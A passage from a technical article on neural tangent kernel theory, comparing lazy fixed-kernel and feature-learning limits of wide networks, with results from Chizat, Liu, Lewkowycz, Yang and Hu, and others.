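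Consequently, no infinite-width limit in this family has outputs that follow a higher-order version of the kernel equation. Huang and Yau's truncated hierarchies, in which the kernel changes, are therefore corrections for finite networks, not infinite-width limits. It also follows that every feature-learning limit starts with an output of exactly zero and produces the same trained function for every random initialization. In the 2018 scaling, by contrast, the trained network's predictions still depend on the random initial function.

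Yang and Hu compared the two limits on Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from a body of text. The word vectors remained essentially random in the fixed-kernel limit, while in the feature-learning limit those for American cities and states separated into two groups. The feature-learning limit also solved word analogies better than finite networks did, and the finite networks approached its performance as they got wider.

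### The scale of the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that a nearly constant kernel is due to the scale of a model's output more than to its number of parameters. They compare two effects of a small gradient step: the relative decrease in the loss and the relative change in the model's derivatives. For squared error, the loss changes much faster than the derivatives if

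$$\kappa=\lVert f-y\rVert\;\frac{\lVert D^2f\rVert}{\lVert Df\rVert^2}\ll1,$$

where $Df$ and $D^2f$ contain the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Training is then lazy, meaning that the model stays close to its linearization.

Multiplying the output by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies $\lVert D^2f\rVert$ by $\alpha$ and $\lVert Df\rVert^2$ by $\alpha^2$. If the output starts at zero, the initial error does not change, and $\kappa$ falls like $1/\alpha$. Chizat and colleagues prove that in this case, over a fixed training time, the model's outputs differ from those of its linearization by at most order $1/\alpha$. (They also divide the loss by $\alpha^2$, which keeps the speed of training the same.)

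The argument works even for a single neuron $f=\alpha\,a\,h$, where $h$ is the preactivation at one input of length 1, and $a$ and the input weights are trained with a learning rate of $1/\alpha^2$. If $a=0$ and $h=\sqrt2$ at initialization, the kernel $a^2+h^2$ starts at 2 and follows $\Theta_t^2=4+4f_t^2/\alpha^2$. For $\alpha=100$, it rises to 2.0001 as the output goes from 0 to 1, the same change as in the ordinary network of width 10,000. But another random draw of $h$ would give a different initial kernel, so a large scale keeps the kernel nearly constant during training without making it deterministic. The mean-field kernel is deterministic, but it changes during training.

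For a hidden layer of $n$ neurons with output factor $\alpha(n)$, Chizat and colleagues bound the average $\kappa$ at initialization by a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{n\,\alpha(n)}.$$

Both terms vanish when $\alpha(n)=1/\sqrt n$, but the second stays at order one when $\alpha(n)=1/n$, which makes $1/n$ the critical scaling. The 2018 network is thus a mean-field network with its output multiplied by $\sqrt n$.

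In the experiments in "On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming", lazy networks generalized worse. One series trained ReLU networks to imitate a three-neuron network with 100-dimensional inputs. With an output factor of $1/n$, the test error stayed near zero as the networks got wider, but with $1/\sqrt n$ it was much higher. Another series trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 7 or 8 times their usual number of channels. Setting the output scale to $\alpha=10^7$ made them effectively linear in their parameters.

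| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearized networks did not even fit their training images, although they had far more parameters than images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which for the kernel means very small eigenvalues. The gap in test accuracy therefore reflects both slow training and the lack of feature learning. Fixed kernels can also achieve higher accuracy than these linearized networks did, since Chizat and colleagues list two other methods with fixed features that reach 82% and 84%.

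### Why the second derivatives vanish

*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) starts from the fact that a model's kernel is constant exactly when the model is linear in its parameters. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output, measures the departure from linearity. If its norm is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance $R$ of the initial parameters, the gradient changes by at most $\varepsilon R$ in that region, and the kernel by at most a constant times $\varepsilon R$. It remains to explain why a wide network's Hessian is so much smaller than its gradient.

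Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, a one-dimensional input $x$, fixed output weights $a_j=\pm1$ and trainable input weights. Each input weight affects only its own neuron, so the Hessian is diagonal:

$$\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial w_j^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,a_j\,\sigma''(w_jx)\,x^2,\qquad \lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma'(w_jx)^2\,x^2.$$

The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which here is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The gradient also has entries of order $1/\sqrt n$, but it has $n$ of them, so its length is of order one.

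This gap disappears in the mean-field scaling. To compare the two scalings, we can divide the parameters by $\sqrt n$ so that the learning rate is 1 again. The gradient still has length of order one, but each entry of the Hessian is $a_j\,\sigma''(w_jx)\,x^2$, with no factor of $n$.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for deep networks with smooth activation functions, the Hessian's norm is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, throughout a ball of any fixed radius around the initial parameters. The width of the narrowest hidden layer is $n$. The result also covers convolutional and residual networks.

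They reject the common explanation that the kernel stays constant because the parameters hardly move. Each parameter moves little, but the distance the whole parameter vector travels does not shrink with width. They also distinguish wide networks from Chizat and colleagues' rescaled models. Multiplying an output that starts at zero by a large $\alpha$ is equivalent to training the original model on the labels $y/\alpha$, which are close to zero, and nobody does this with ordinary wide networks.

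The two accounts are closely related, because the factor of $\sqrt n$ between the mean-field and 2018 scalings is an example of $\alpha$ and has the predicted effect on $\kappa$. The rescaling argument leaves out why the output does not explode. The random initial output of a mean-field network is only about $1/\sqrt n$, because the contributions of many neurons cancel, so multiplying it by $\sqrt n$ gives an output of order one.

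### A nonlinear output and a narrow layer

Liu and colleagues' counterexamples keep the 2018 scaling and change the architecture. Suppose a wide network $f$ has a fixed kernel $\Theta_\infty$, and apply a nonlinear function $\phi$ to its output. By the chain rule, the kernel of $\phi(f)$ is

$$\phi'\big(f_t(x)\big)\,\phi'\big(f_t(x')\big)\,\Theta_\infty(x,x'),$$

which changes whenever the output does. With the sigmoid function $\phi(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, the slope $\phi'$ equals $\phi(1-\phi)$. As the final output at $x$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the kernel of $x$ with itself drops to 13% of its initial value. This happens at any width, even though each parameter moves by only about $1/\sqrt n$. The Hessian now contains the term $\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^T$, whose norm is of order one.

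This kernel changes without any feature learning. The hidden layers behave exactly as they do without $\phi$. If $\phi$ is treated as part of the loss, as the softmax function is in classification, the kernel is constant again.

A narrow layer between wide ones causes a more serious failure, even if it is linear. The smallest example is a bottleneck of one neuron in a network with only linear activations and one training input of length 1. A wide network below the bottleneck computes the neuron's value $g$, and a wide network above it multiplies this value by a slope $s$, so that $f=s\,g$. Both $g$ and $s$ are sums of $n$ products of random weights, divided by $\sqrt n$. In the limit they start as independent standard normal variables, and each has its own constant kernel of 2. The kernel of the full network is

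$$\Theta=2\,(g^2+s^2).$$

Nothing averages out the randomness of $g$ and $s$, so at infinite width the initial kernel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4. Nor is it constant, since training gives

$$\Theta_t^2=\Theta_0^2+16\,\big(f_t^2-f_0^2\big).$$

If the network starts at $g=0$ and $s=1$, the kernel rises from 2 to about 4.5 as the output goes from 0 to 1. Neither of the 2018 theorems holds here. The kernel is twice the kernel $a^2+w^2$ of the two-weight network $f(x)=a\,w\,x$ at $x=1$, so the infinitely many neurons on either side of the bottleneck only change the speed of training. With $k$ neurons in the bottleneck, the kernel's relative standard deviation is $1/\sqrt k$ and its drift is of order $1/k$, as in a linear network with one hidden layer of width $k$.

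### Steps that are too large for a fixed kernel

When the kernel is fixed, each gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on squared error multiplies the error along each eigenvector by $1-\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by $N$. The error shrinks along every eigenvector only if $\eta$ is below $2/\mu_{\max}$. Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457 on a batch of MNIST digits, for which this limit would be about 44.

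In the NTK parameterization, the largest stable learning rate does not depend on the width $n$. In the usual software convention, the kernel grows in proportion to $n$, so the largest stable learning rate falls like $1/n$. Yang and Hu confirmed this $1/n$ scaling on CIFAR-10 with ReLU networks that had two hidden layers, and found that the largest stable learning rate stayed constant in their own parameterization.

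Above the limit, a fixed kernel would make the error grow forever. In a finite network, the growing output eventually changes the kernel. Lewkowycz and colleagues studied this in 2020 in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, using the linear network with one hidden layer. For one input of length 1 and a target of 0, a gradient step on all the weights gives exactly

$$f_{t+1}=f_t\Big(1-\eta\,\Theta_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{n}\Big),\qquad \Theta_{t+1}=\Theta_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\,\big(\eta\,\Theta_t-4\big).$$

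Suppose $n=10{,}000$, $\Theta_0=2$, $f_0=1$ and $\eta=1.5$, which is above the stability limit of 1. At first the output roughly doubles in size and changes sign at every step.

| Step | Size of the output | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.95 |
| 7 | 57 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.26 |
| late in training | near 0 | 0.15 |

By step 7 the kernel has fallen below $2/\eta\approx1.33$, so the error can shrink. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult mechanism, because the loss first shoots up and the network then lands in a region with a smaller kernel. It occurs when $\eta\,\Theta_0$ is between 2 and 4. Above 4, the kernel grows along with the output, and training diverges.

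Increasing the width delays the catapult but does not prevent it. The kernel starts to change noticeably when the output reaches order $\sqrt n$, which takes a number of steps proportional to $\ln n$. A network of width 1,000,000 needs about three more steps than one of width 10,000. Yang and Hu point out that this does not contradict their classification, which holds the number of steps fixed as the width grows.

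Huang and Deng review experiments with full-batch gradient descent in which the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian rises during training until it is close to the stability limit $2/\eta$, a state called the edge of stability. For a model that is linear in its parameters and trained with squared error, the nonzero eigenvalues of this Hessian equal those of the kernel matrix divided by $N$ and stay constant during training. So if the largest eigenvalue rises under squared error, the network has left the fixed-kernel regime.

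### Other optimizers

Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, prove that Newton's method, like gradient descent, has a fixed limiting kernel. Newton's method uses the second derivatives of the loss to choose its steps, and their version adds a small positive number to the Hessian's diagonal. Their network has one hidden layer, a smooth and bounded activation function and an output factor of $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ strictly between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The number of steps stays fixed as the width grows.

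If the added number is $\gamma\,n^{1-2\beta}$, a full Newton step in the limit removes a fraction $\mu/(\mu+\gamma)$ of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$. The two largest eigenvalues in the MNIST example are 0.0457 and 0.00108, so with $\gamma=0.001$ the step removes 98% of the error along the first eigenvector and 52% along the second. Gradient descent reduces the first component at 42 times the rate of the second.

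The scaling also matters for these methods. Riedl and colleagues cite work on a parameterization in which several second-order methods keep learning features as the width increases.

### Measurements in trained networks

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort and colleagues gave early evidence that the kernel of ordinary image classifiers changed rapidly during the first few passes through the training data and more slowly afterwards. Kernels from partly trained networks also predicted much better than the initial kernel, so the changes were useful for the task and went beyond the growth that Jacot and colleagues had seen in their narrower networks.

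St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured the hidden activations instead of the kernel. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of a text dataset and compared the last hidden layer with its initial state. Dividing the first row of the table by $\sqrt n$ gives the last row.

| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
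|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole vector of changes | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in a single neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |
| Root mean square per neuron | 0.049 | 0.061 |

St-Arnaud and colleagues conclude that the layer as a whole keeps moving at large widths and question whether "lazy" is the right word. The 2018 theory also predicts that the length in the first row does not vanish, since $n$ changes of size $1/\sqrt n$ have a combined length of order one. The initial activation vector has length of order $\sqrt n$, so the relative change still goes to zero.

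The theory also predicts that when the width triples, the length stays about the same and the change per neuron falls by a factor of 1.7. In the experiment, both increased. Two widths are too few to establish a trend, and differences in how far the networks had trained could have caused the increases. But these results do not support the study's statement that the changes in individual neurons vanish.

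St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product of the hidden activations at two inputs changes during training, even in the limit. They use the plain sum over neurons, which is of order $n$ and changes by order one. Yang and Hu divide this sum by $n$, so the change vanishes in the limit. The kernel contains the sum divided by $n$, so Theorem 2 is unaffected.

Their other objection is that Yang and Hu's result relies on linear activation functions and a single hidden layer. This is true of the Word2Vec experiment, but the classification theorem covers tanh and smooth versions of ReLU at any depth. A nonlinear layer would not have made the fixed-kernel word vectors very informative either. Each word has its own input coordinate, so the input vectors of any two different words are orthogonal, and the limiting kernel has the same value for every such pair.

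### A model of real networks or a reference case

Yang and Hu call the absence of feature learning a fatal weakness of the theory as a model of practical networks. Their main argument is that pretraining has no effect in the fixed-kernel limit. A common procedure is to train a network on one task, then replace its last layer and train only the new layer on another task. The result depends only on the inner products of the hidden activations, which pretraining does not change in this limit. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining also has no effect when the whole network is trained on the second task.

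Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, also hold that the theory cannot address feature learning, which they regard as the likely source of neural networks' advantage over other methods, but they also describe a use for the limit. They quote a theorem that, with a suitable initialization, a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer makes predictions within any chosen tolerance of the fixed kernel's, at all inputs in a bounded region and at all training times. The network's test error is then close to the kernel method's. Statisticians can calculate how a kernel method's test error falls as the number of samples grows, and whether any other method could do better, so these results carry over to such networks.

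St-Arnaud and colleagues defend the limit on similar grounds, as a baseline for networks too large to train. They classified MNIST digits with 87.4% accuracy without training a network, using 500 training images and the normalized limiting kernel of a depth-30 ReLU network.

Chizat and colleagues accept that sufficiently wide networks with the standard initialization are lazy, but claim that the networks that perform well in practice are far from this limit. The part of the theory that explains why training succeeds does not depend as heavily on a nearly constant kernel. Liu and colleagues construct wide networks with a nonlinear output whose kernels change by a fixed amount during training, and prove that gradient descent still fits the data. Their proof requires only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue on the training inputs stay above a positive bound throughout training.
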